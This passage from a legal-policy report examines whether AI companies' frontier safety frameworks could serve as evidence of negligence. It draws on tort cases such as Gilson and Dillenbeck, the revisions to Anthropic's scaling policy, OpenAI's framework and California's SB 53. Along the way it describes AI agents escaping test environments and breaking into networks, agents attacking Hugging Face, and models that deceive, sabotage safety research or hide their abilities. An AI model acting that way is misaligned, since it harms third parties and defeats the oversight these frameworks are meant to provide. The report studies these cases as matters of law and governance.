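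An Indiana appeals court applied this reasoning to a claim about a school's response to a medical emergency. According to a summary by Indiana Courts (2010), the judges criticized an instruction that let the jury find the school negligent for a single omission, such as not forming a first aid team, without considering whether reasonable care required one. An AI company with a vacant safety post could make the same objection.

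New York goes further in protecting companies. Estelle Gilson was back in her seat at the Metropolitan Opera after an intermission when Donald Taitt, who had Parkinson's disease, returned to the same row in the dark without an usher. She stepped into the aisle to let him pass. He lost his balance and fell onto her, knocking her down four steps into the balcony railing. Under the opera's staff guidelines, ushers should escort ticket holders with flashlights when the lights are low.

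The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, rejected her claim in *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005). Judge Ciparick's main holding was that a theatre has no duty to escort an infirm patron to his seat. Gilson had also argued that the guidelines were independent evidence of negligence. Ciparick answered that they went beyond ordinary care and that, in the words of an earlier decision, "breach cannot be considered evidence of negligence" when internal rules do so.

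The weakness of the New York rule is that someone must decide what reasonable care requires, normally a question for the jury, before concluding that a company's rule exceeds it. Judge G.B. Smith, dissenting in *Gilson*, would have let a jury decide whether the staff acted reasonably, and noted that the opera's own policy recognized the importance of a flashlight.

Lower courts apply the rule. New York Appellate Digest's *Allowing in Evidence Internal Rules Which Imposed a Higher Standard of Care* (2016) describes a case, apparently about a subway train, in which an appeal court ordered a new trial on liability, partly because the jury had seen internal rules stricter than the common law. In the same year the Court of Appeals applied *Gilson* to a youth hockey association that, despite a zero-tolerance policy, had not ejected abusive spectators before an assault. New York Appellate Digest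 quotes the court's holding that a policy exceeding ordinary care cannot be a basis for liability.

### California's more receptive rule

In January 1962, Officer Abraham Weber was driving through rain to a suspected bank robbery in Los Angeles, with his siren on, when his car collided with Arthur Dillenbeck's at an intersection. Dillenbeck died two days later. Several witnesses testified that Dillenbeck had a green light. Several put Weber's speed at 40 to 60 miles per hour, while Weber said he was doing 30. The police department told officers in its training bulletins to slow to about 15 miles per hour when crossing a blind intersection against a signal. The trial judge kept the bulletins from the jury, which found for the city by ten votes to two.

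In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court reversed. Justice Tobriner reasoned that an employer's safety rule reflects an informed judgment about which precautions are feasible without unduly hindering the employer's work, and that this judgment can help a jury apply the vague standard of due care. He also held that an employee's failure to follow such a rule is itself evidence of carelessness, whatever the rule requires.

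The city objected that the bulletins were only guidance, but the court asked whether they specifically indicated how the department had balanced efficiency against public safety. A guideline could pass this test even if it left officers some discretion, but not if it merely told them to be careful, because that would give the jury nothing to apply. Two dissenting judges thought the bulletins were plainly lectures and that the majority had taken a few sentences out of context.

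Anthropic's 2023 promise to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute would probably pass the California test, because the company chose a specific interval that balanced safety against the cost of testing. xAI's list of steps that it "may" take in an emergency would be weaker evidence, although a court would not exclude it just because the steps are optional.

Tobriner also addressed the concern behind the New York rule, noting that an employer can still tell the jury it wrote a rule out of "an excess of caution". His example was a bulletin that told officers to assume all other motorists were partially deaf. The jury then decides how much weight the rule deserves, whereas a New York judge may keep the jury from seeing it. In *Dillenbeck*, the court decided only that the bulletins were admissible. It did not decide whether they set the right standard or whether Weber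 was negligent.

The idea that disobedience is evidence of carelessness works less well for organizational fault. It fits when an evaluator skips a test that the company's framework requires, and the company is then vicariously liable. If the company never assigned the test to anyone, no employee disobeyed, and the victim has to rely on the framework as evidence of what was feasible.

*Dillenbeck* also helps victims because the court held that the plaintiffs' lawyers should have been able to question Weber about what he knew. According to the bulletins, buildings and closed car windows muffle a siren. If Weber knew this, the jury should have compared him with a reasonable officer who also knew it. Mukherjee and Chang similarly propose judging an AI company by the standard of a "reasonable AI developer" who has an expert's knowledge.

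### Promises that others rely on

A victim may need the framework to show that the company owed a duty at all. American law does not generally require anyone to prevent a third party from causing harm. If a criminal uses a released model to attack a hospital, the company may argue that it had no duty to stop the attack. The hospital could answer that the company took on that duty when it promised to monitor for misuse.

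The usual starting point is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It covers anyone who undertakes to provide a service to another person and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect a third person or that person's property. If the provider performs carelessly and physical harm results, the provider is liable to the third person in any of three situations:

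- the carelessness increased the risk of harm
- the provider had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third person
- the harm occurred because the other person or the third person relied on the undertaking

The US Supreme Court applied a similar idea in *Indian Towing* (1955), after a tug ran aground near a lighthouse whose light had allegedly gone out. The Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse. Once it did so and sailors came to rely on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or to warn them that it was out.

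Few victims of an AI accident could argue that they relied on the company's framework, because most will never have read it. Even so, reliance may matter in New York. In *Gilson*, the intermediate appeal court held that breach of an unusually strict internal rule is no evidence of negligence "at least where there is no showing of detrimental reliance". Plaintiffs elsewhere have argued that adopting a policy can be a voluntary undertaking. Hurwitz and Lu mention litigation over genetically modified corn sold by the seed company Syngenta, in which the parties disputed whether adopting an industry policy amounted to one.

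The argument would be strongest where a customer gave up its own precaution. Suppose an AI company promises to monitor its agents for attempts to enter other networks, so a hospital cancels its own monitoring. The company never switches the monitoring on, and an agent working for the hospital gets into a clinic's network and ruins the clinic's equipment. The clinic could argue that the damage happened because the hospital relied on the company's promise.

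Reliance by a government would be much harder to prove. A victim might claim that lawmakers chose not to legislate because companies had made commitments at the White House or in Seoul. The victim would have to show that they would otherwise have passed a law and that the law would have prevented the injury. A company that reserved the right to change its framework at any time can also argue that it undertook very little.

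### Frameworks as evidence in AI cases

A voluntary AI standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, can influence a verdict without a statute behind it. Some scholars go further and conclude that voluntary standards already carry legal force in the United States, because courts judge defendants by reasonable practice instead of common practice. But "legal force" suggests more than the cases support, because courts decide for themselves what is reasonable and can reject a voluntary standard as freely as Hand rejected the tug owners' habits.

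In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) considers early AI standards too vague to settle much. NIST's document lists principles such as safety, privacy and fairness, leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment", and states that experts have not agreed on reliable ways to measure these principles. A California court might well find that the document fails the test in *Dillenbeck*. A company's own framework can be more specific because it only has to settle what that company will do.

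Choi also considers whether courts should instead hold AI developers to customary care, the standard they apply to doctors and lawyers. A doctor who follows an established school of practice is not negligent, even if other schools strongly disagree. Choi finds this arguably a better fit for AI while methods are changing quickly. If courts adopted it, *The T.J. Hooper* would lose most of its relevance, and frameworks would become much more important as evidence of what developers accept. A company could defend itself by showing that it followed a respectable minority approach. But courts have a good reason to refuse, because AI developers need no licence. Hurwitz and Lu observe that customary care usually applies to self-regulating professions, whose members need a licence and can lose it.

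Van der Merwe and colleagues argue more cautiously that compliance with standards is evidence of reasonable care but not a safe harbour. They also note that judges and juries will need experts to explain the technology, but many leading researchers have close professional and social ties to the companies. A framework partly makes up for those ties, because the company's own specialists described the necessary precautions before any dispute arose. Lawyers writing in Corporate Compliance Insights expect plaintiffs to turn to such documents partly because no federal AI statute provides a benchmark.

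Frameworks are most persuasive as evidence of what a company knew. A company that has set a threshold for help with biological weapons can hardly argue that such misuse was unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang note that courts in product liability cases have long admitted companies' internal safety reports and risk analyses for this purpose. In a suit that a mother brought against Character Technologies after her son's suicide, the court let her negligence claim proceed on the allegation that the chatbot's developers knew of its risks, according to the newsletter fathomai.

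In a summary published by The ALI Adviser, Ramakrishnan argues that courts should adopt a "malfunction doctrine" in negligence. If an AI system injured someone by doing what would be a serious wrong if a human did it, such as theft or deceit, the victim could reach the jury without further evidence that the company was careless. This could make frameworks less important to victims, and the company might instead be the one to show the jury its framework, as evidence that it had taken care.

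### The hospital's case from state to state

Suppose the company in the hypothetical hospital case had promised in its framework that an engineer would confirm, after every change, that test environments were still closed, but had never assigned anyone to do it. If the jury saw this promise, the hospital could more easily prove that the company knew about the danger and considered the check feasible. The promise would not prove that reasonable care required the check or that other companies performed it. The hospital would also still have to prove causation.

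A California judge would probably admit the promise as a specific safety rule and let the company argue that it had been overcautious. An Illinois jury could treat the promise much like evidence of custom. An Indiana jury could also see it, but the judge could not tell jurors that it showed what the company considered ordinary care.

A New York judge would first have to decide whether the promise went beyond reasonable care. The hospital could argue that it did not, because the check is cheap and agents have escaped from test environments before. If the company had instead promised to keep a containment team on duty day and night, the judge might find that this promise exceeded reasonable care, and its failure to provide the team would then not count as evidence of negligence.

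A company cannot know in advance which of these rules will apply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered in California, but a court may apply the law of the state where the injury happened, and an escaped agent could damage computers in many states.

If German courts extended the fowl pest rule to escaped agents, a company would have to prove that it was not at fault. That would be very difficult if it had promised in writing to perform the missing check.

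## What the frameworks commit companies to, and how that has changed

A specific promise to check test environments would help the hospital in most of the courts discussed so far, while a vague promise to test agents responsibly would help it very little. The frameworks contain both kinds of promise, sometimes in the same sentence. Companies also revise the frameworks often, so a court would first have to determine which version applied on the day of the accident.

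### Firm and soft wording at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. Under it, the company publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and the protections against them, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for improving those protections.

A judge could check some of the promises against a calendar or a staff list. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, update its board quarterly on staff reports of possible breaches, and share unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. It also promises to "maintain the position" of Responsible Scaling Officer, so leaving the post empty for a year would be a plain breach.

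Other commitments are much weaker. The company will "work toward a practice of" seeking external review and "strive to avoid" lowering its Roadmap goals simply because it cannot reach them. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it "will promptly notify the Board" but only "may provide public notice".

When a Risk Report describes a protection, Anthropic promises to keep to that description "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Suppose a Risk Report stated that an engineer confirms after every change that test environments are closed, and the engineers then stopped checking. Anthropic could still keep this promise by disclosing the change in its next report, perhaps months after an agent had escaped. The policy adds only that the company should make a strong attempt to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk.

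The hospital could still use such a report as evidence, and would probably find more in it than in the policy itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on isolating models during training and evaluation and on reviewing code changes. The policy sets no detailed procedure for either.

The policy also gives its own officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". The chief executive and the officer together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. A court would not have to accept their interpretation, but it would have little else to rely on where the wording is vague.

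### The five companies compared

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders, who make the decision, and a board committee can overrule them.

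The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels." Before the company releases a model that reaches one, the framework calls for a review of the safety case, a structured argument that risks are acceptably low. Meta's framework of February 2025 starts from catastrophic outcomes and uses as its test whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. xAI, which became part of SpaceX in 2026, published its framework in August 2025.

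| Company and version | Definite promise | Left to the company's judgment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Whether the benefits of a model justify its risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the Trust |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Do not release a model with a High ability without sufficient safeguards | Whether the safeguards are sufficient | Company leaders, advised by an internal group and overseen by a board committee |
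| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Review the safety case before releasing a model at a critical level | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Internal safety councils |
| Meta, February 2025 | Stop developing a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe if Meta cannot reduce the risk | Whether the model would do so | Senior leaders |
| xAI, August 2025 | Do not deploy a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test | Which steps to take in an emergency | Designated "risk owners" |

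For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the definite promise depends on the judgment in the next column. For example, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases certain models, but it decides what is sufficient. xAI's percentage limit is easier to apply because anyone with access to the model can run the test, but xAI avoided the limit by arguing that it did not cover a coding model.

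All five companies can change their frameworks without outside approval. Anthropic has the most formal procedure. Its board must still approve changes after consultation with the Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect, with a log of the changes. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and the company's leaders decide whether to adopt them.

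### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic makes three commitments that apply only in certain competitive situations. If it has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a model capable of dramatically accelerating AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match their protections, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

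The other companies also take their competitors into account. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta's use of "uniquely" has a related effect, because a model may not cross the threshold if people could cause the same harm with existing tools.

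Such conditions make a breach hard to prove. A plaintiff who accused Anthropic of failing to delay would need evidence about several rivals' unreleased models and private security measures, and evidence of what Anthropic knew about them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies.

The commitment to match a better protection is more useful to a plaintiff. It resembles Learned Hand's reasoning about the tugs without radios, because one careful company's practice becomes a reason for others to follow when the cost is reasonable. If a rival published a cheap method for keeping test environments closed, Anthropic would have difficulty arguing that the method had no bearing on what it should have done.

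### Why thresholds are harder to judge than governance

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an example of what a judge would have to interpret. The company worries that models could speed up AI research so much that other dangers arrive before anyone is ready. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and automation is probably the cause.

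The test for acceleration is double the normal rate of progress, or two years' worth in one year. Anthropic's example assumes that computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain (3 × 3). Because progress compounds, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

To apply this test, a judge would have to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without significant help from AI. The judge would also have to find the fastest progress over at least three generations of models before that help began, and decide whether automation plausibly explains much of the difference. Anthropic has rewritten the definition several times and acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

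On November 5, 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low. But METR, which had access to extensive private data, thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. On November 9, Anthropic published test results for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 and wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for automated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is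 heading.

The legal effect of that announcement is also uncertain. Anthropic promises an external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that the company concludes has crossed the threshold. Its lawyers could argue that a conclusion about future models does not trigger the promise for current ones.

A judge could determine whether such a review took place without resolving any of this. Governance provisions also contain loose words, such as "promptly" and "regularly", but courts routinely interpret those words in contracts and statutes. The evidence would also be familiar to judges: minutes, emails and testimony about who received a report. However, a company can satisfy governance provisions with poor work. Anthropic would keep its promise to update its board quarterly whether the update was thorough or two sentences long.

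### From a pause to a plan

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them after a major rewrite in February 2026. In the first version, the company said it would pause training if a model became too dangerous for the protections in place.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards but replaced several precise rules with general ones. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance and instead required a case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It dropped the sixfold safety margin because the science could not support such exact predictions. It also extended the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize the frequency of tests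 over their quality.

On the same day, Anthropic disclosed that it had not fully complied with the first version. Its latest evaluations had finished three days late, some had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one field the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new version relaxed two of the rules the company had broken, those on timing and the margin. That may have been sensible, since a rule that rushes testers can make testing worse. But a company that can rewrite its own rules after breaking them is much less constrained than one that answers to a regulator.

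In May 2025, the month it first put its AI Safety Level 3 protections into effect, Anthropic narrowed the level's security standard. The earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk.

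Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company had measures to keep risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause that had been in the policy's footnotes since 2023. It originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic could lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections.

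Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it recommended for the whole industry, and said of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Protection against theft of model weights by the most capable states, for example, became a recommendation. Anthropic did not lower the protections it already had. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to commit to strong future protections and reserve the right to weaken them if competitors did less, whereas it now commits to weaker ones and promises to strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

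The rewrite also removed a duty that Anthropic was close to triggering. Under version 2.2, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make a written case showing how it had dealt with the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the duty. Although the duty had not been triggered, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

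Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April, Anthropic strengthened its governance provisions by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it narrowed its promise to share fully unredacted Risk Reports from all regular staff to 200 employees, because the company was growing and some information was highly sensitive.

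### The reasons for dropping the pause

Anthropic's main argument was that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced version 3.0. First, thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company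 might be unable to provide some of the protections planned for later levels. Anthropic wrote that it could have defined those levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, was also concerned about incentives. According to Williams and Freund's summary, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have meant very costly protections or even a pause. Karnofsky felt strong pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that protections were on track, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. His account deserves weight because it is unflattering to his employer. Self-imposed rules have this weakness in general, since the company that would bear the burden of crossing a threshold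 also decides whether it has crossed it.

Competition is a good reason to make a pause conditional, but a much weaker reason to limit organizational promises, because a rival gains almost nothing when Anthropic keeps an officer position filled. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have made more unconditional commitments without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its Roadmap goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level. Those commitments would also be among the easiest for a court to judge.

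Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the revision but came to see it more favorably. They reasoned that Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and honestly explain why, and they preferred the last option. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports.

Anthropic has since paused general release of new advanced models, although it had not promised to do so. Its chief executive announced the pause on November 30, 2026, saying it would allow safety measures to keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the company's steps as voluntary, so Anthropic can end the pause when it chooses.

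### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, less than two weeks before California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

Anthropic said in its announcement that its voluntary policy would continue to describe what it believed best practice should be, even where that differed from the law. It praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later once models get more capable". Two months later, Anthropic abandoned the commitment to pause in its voluntary policy, but it did so openly and explained the change at length.

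The two documents cover different risks. The compliance framework deals with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control over them. By July 2026 Anthropic also listed harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy now has thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might commit sabotage in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks without explanation, along with a passage on cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing but had never made a formal category.

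An agent that broke into a hospital's network might therefore fall more directly under the compliance framework than under the voluntary policy. Even the term "catastrophic risk" differs between the two, because Anthropic's voluntary policy uses it in its plain meaning, for threats such as the destabilization of global systems, and leaves statutory definitions to the compliance documents. A lawyer could not assume that a promise in one document applied to the other.

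The Roadmap has a third status, because Anthropic calls the goals in it public targets and not "hard commitments". Some of them are nevertheless more specific than anything in the policy. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records one goal set in February 2026 with a deadline of January 1, 2027. Anthropic would build an internal method for finding ways around its filters against chemical and biological weapons, and the method had to perform at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on October 6, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties run between April and September.

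Under the California test in *Dillenbeck*, a court might find such a goal more useful than a formal promise to act responsibly, because the goal identifies a precaution and a way to measure it. Labeling the goal "nonbinding" would not settle whether a jury could see it. But Anthropic assessed its own work here, and an opponent would want to examine the comparison.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI began revising its Preparedness Framework after an accident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, cited the attack and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Constantin also reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added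 a computing overhead of about 20%.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. This meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's 2025 framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, but gave little indication of what those would be. OpenAI therefore had to define them when it was about to need them. Anthropic had been in a similar position because it had left the later levels of its policy largely undefined. A framework written this way is poor protection against hindsight, because the company settles the important details only when the danger is close and it has the most to lose by being strict.

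OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, mixes firm and soft wording. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before it continued any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. But it called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because the behaviour of AI models is harder to predict than that of aircraft or nuclear plants. A plaintiff would quote the first phrase to a jury, and OpenAI would respond with the second. OpenAI also said it was working on a framework to codify these practices.

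In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards during research, during internal use and after release, including isolated test environments and close monitoring. A description of current practice can be better evidence than a promise because it records what the company says it does.

Responsibility for these rules was also in dispute. The Financial Times reported that, in July 2026, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). For organizational fault, the team's tasks matter more than its name. If OpenAI moved each task to a named person elsewhere, it may have been as well organized as before. If a task got lost in the move, OpenAI would have the same problem as the company whose teams each assumed that someone else had checked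 the connection.

Outsiders and companies can also disagree about what existing wording requires, as they did over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Studies that score the companies

Researchers have scored both the frameworks' texts and the companies' behavior. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored the texts of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria for identifying, analyzing and treating risks, and for governing the whole process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the companies never undertook to meet them, so the low scores do not show that any company broke a promise.

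In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score sixteen companies' publicly disclosed behavior against the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

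The zeros show that outsiders could not verify the commitment, but they do not show that the companies ignored it, because the study could count only what was public. A company that protects its weights well may have good reasons not to describe how. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff could demand the internal records that the researchers lacked.

Few studies have compared a company's internal conduct with its own framework. Anthropic's review of its lapses in 2024 did, but the company conducted it itself. Its policy now provides for an outside review about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. If a court could obtain the reviewer's findings, they would be much stronger evidence about organizational fault than any score based on published documents.

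### Do the frameworks add up to a custom?

Eleven companies followed Anthropic in publishing frameworks, and many modeled theirs on its policy. This explains why the documents arrange thresholds, tests and safeguards in much the same way. It also makes their similarity weaker evidence of custom, because a company can copy a document without the experience that gives a custom its value.

The frameworks differ on the points that would matter most in a lawsuit. They list different risks, and their thresholds measure different things. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a company adopting the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score 52%, while the best actual framework scored 35%. Each company therefore omits much that at least one other includes. The clauses about competitors also suggest a lack of agreement, since a company that will keep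 a precaution only if others do has not accepted it as a minimum.

A narrower claim of custom is more plausible. Nearly all the frameworks include security for model weights, and Anthropic reports that some other companies have adopted filters against biological weapons similar to its own. A plaintiff who could prove that most frontier companies actually run such filters would have a reasonable argument that a company without them fell below industry practice.

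Governance provisions are the easiest for a judge to apply, but they vary too much to support a claim of industry custom. In 2025, for example, most of the companies had not appointed a risk officer for AI safety. A plaintiff could cite Anthropic's promise of a Responsible Scaling Officer against it, but would have to persuade the court that reasonable care required such an officer when suing a rival that had never promised one.

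## Laws that require companies to follow their own frameworks

If a statute requires a company to follow its own framework, the authorities can penalize the company for breaking that framework without proving negligence. California was the first American state to pass such a statute for frontier AI, and New York and Illinois followed. The European Union's rules go further because its regulator can also decide that a company's commitments are inadequate.

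Legislators have used this technique in other industries. An American food factory generally has to write its own food safety plan, identifying the hazards in its process and the controls for each. The factory must then follow the plan, and federal inspectors can object if it doesn't or if the plan overlooks a hazard. The technique suits industries in which companies understand their processes better than the state does. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) gives much the same reason for California's approach. Frontier companies hold much of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices and has public bodies verify what they report. Writing rules too early could lock in bad policy, but waiting for better evidence could leave the public exposed.

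### What California requires companies to write

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large developers must publish a framework, and only they face the act's civil penalties.

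The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, which is close to how Anthropic described its own policy in 2023. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

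A framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using models inside the company. The ninth subject is "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". Legislators did not specify these practices or require a safety officer, board committee or internal audit, so a company could probably cover the subject by writing only that its chief executive oversees the process.

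The act directly prescribes one part of the organization, an internal reporting line, so a company cannot remove it by editing its framework. A large developer must give employees who work on serious safety risks a way to anonymously report dangers or breaches of the act. It must give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports at least once a quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

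### Keeping to the framework and changing it

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. If a company commits in its framework to having a safety officer report to the board every quarter, then leaves the post empty for a year, it has broken the law even if none of its models has harmed anyone. If it had promised only that someone would report "as appropriate", the vacancy might be lawful. SB 53 therefore requires a company to cover the ten subjects and keep its commitments, but does not require those commitments to be adequate.

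The act also bans large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, and bans all frontier developers from making such statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The second ban is not limited to the framework. This matters for a company like Anthropic, which keeps its voluntary policy separate from the compliance document it wrote for SB 53. Breaking a promise in the voluntary policy may not breach the duty to follow the framework, but claiming to keep that promise while breaking it could be a misleading statement.

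A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The reasonableness requirement makes organizational fault relevant under the act. Suppose a company's directors announce that engineers recheck every test environment, and they believe it because nobody told them the checks had stopped. They acted in good faith, but whether the statement was reasonable depends on what the company did to find out if it was true. A company with no reliable reporting to its board would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable.

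Companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and can change them at any time without permission. After a material change, a company has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Legislators set no standard for the justification and did not forbid companies from weakening their promises. They also did not specify whether the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one. If the old version does not, a company accused of a breach could argue that it had already changed the rule internally.

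Only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty, which depends on severity and is at most $1 million per violation. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the exemption for good-faith statements. For any company that must publish a framework, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The total penalty could be much higher if each month of a vacancy counted as a separate violation, but the act does not define a violation. The penalty section does not mention injunctions.

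### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute about the duty to comply arose within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking the framework, and therefore SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

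The disputed clause concerned safeguards against misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI's framework called for these safeguards on models with High cybersecurity risk, to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

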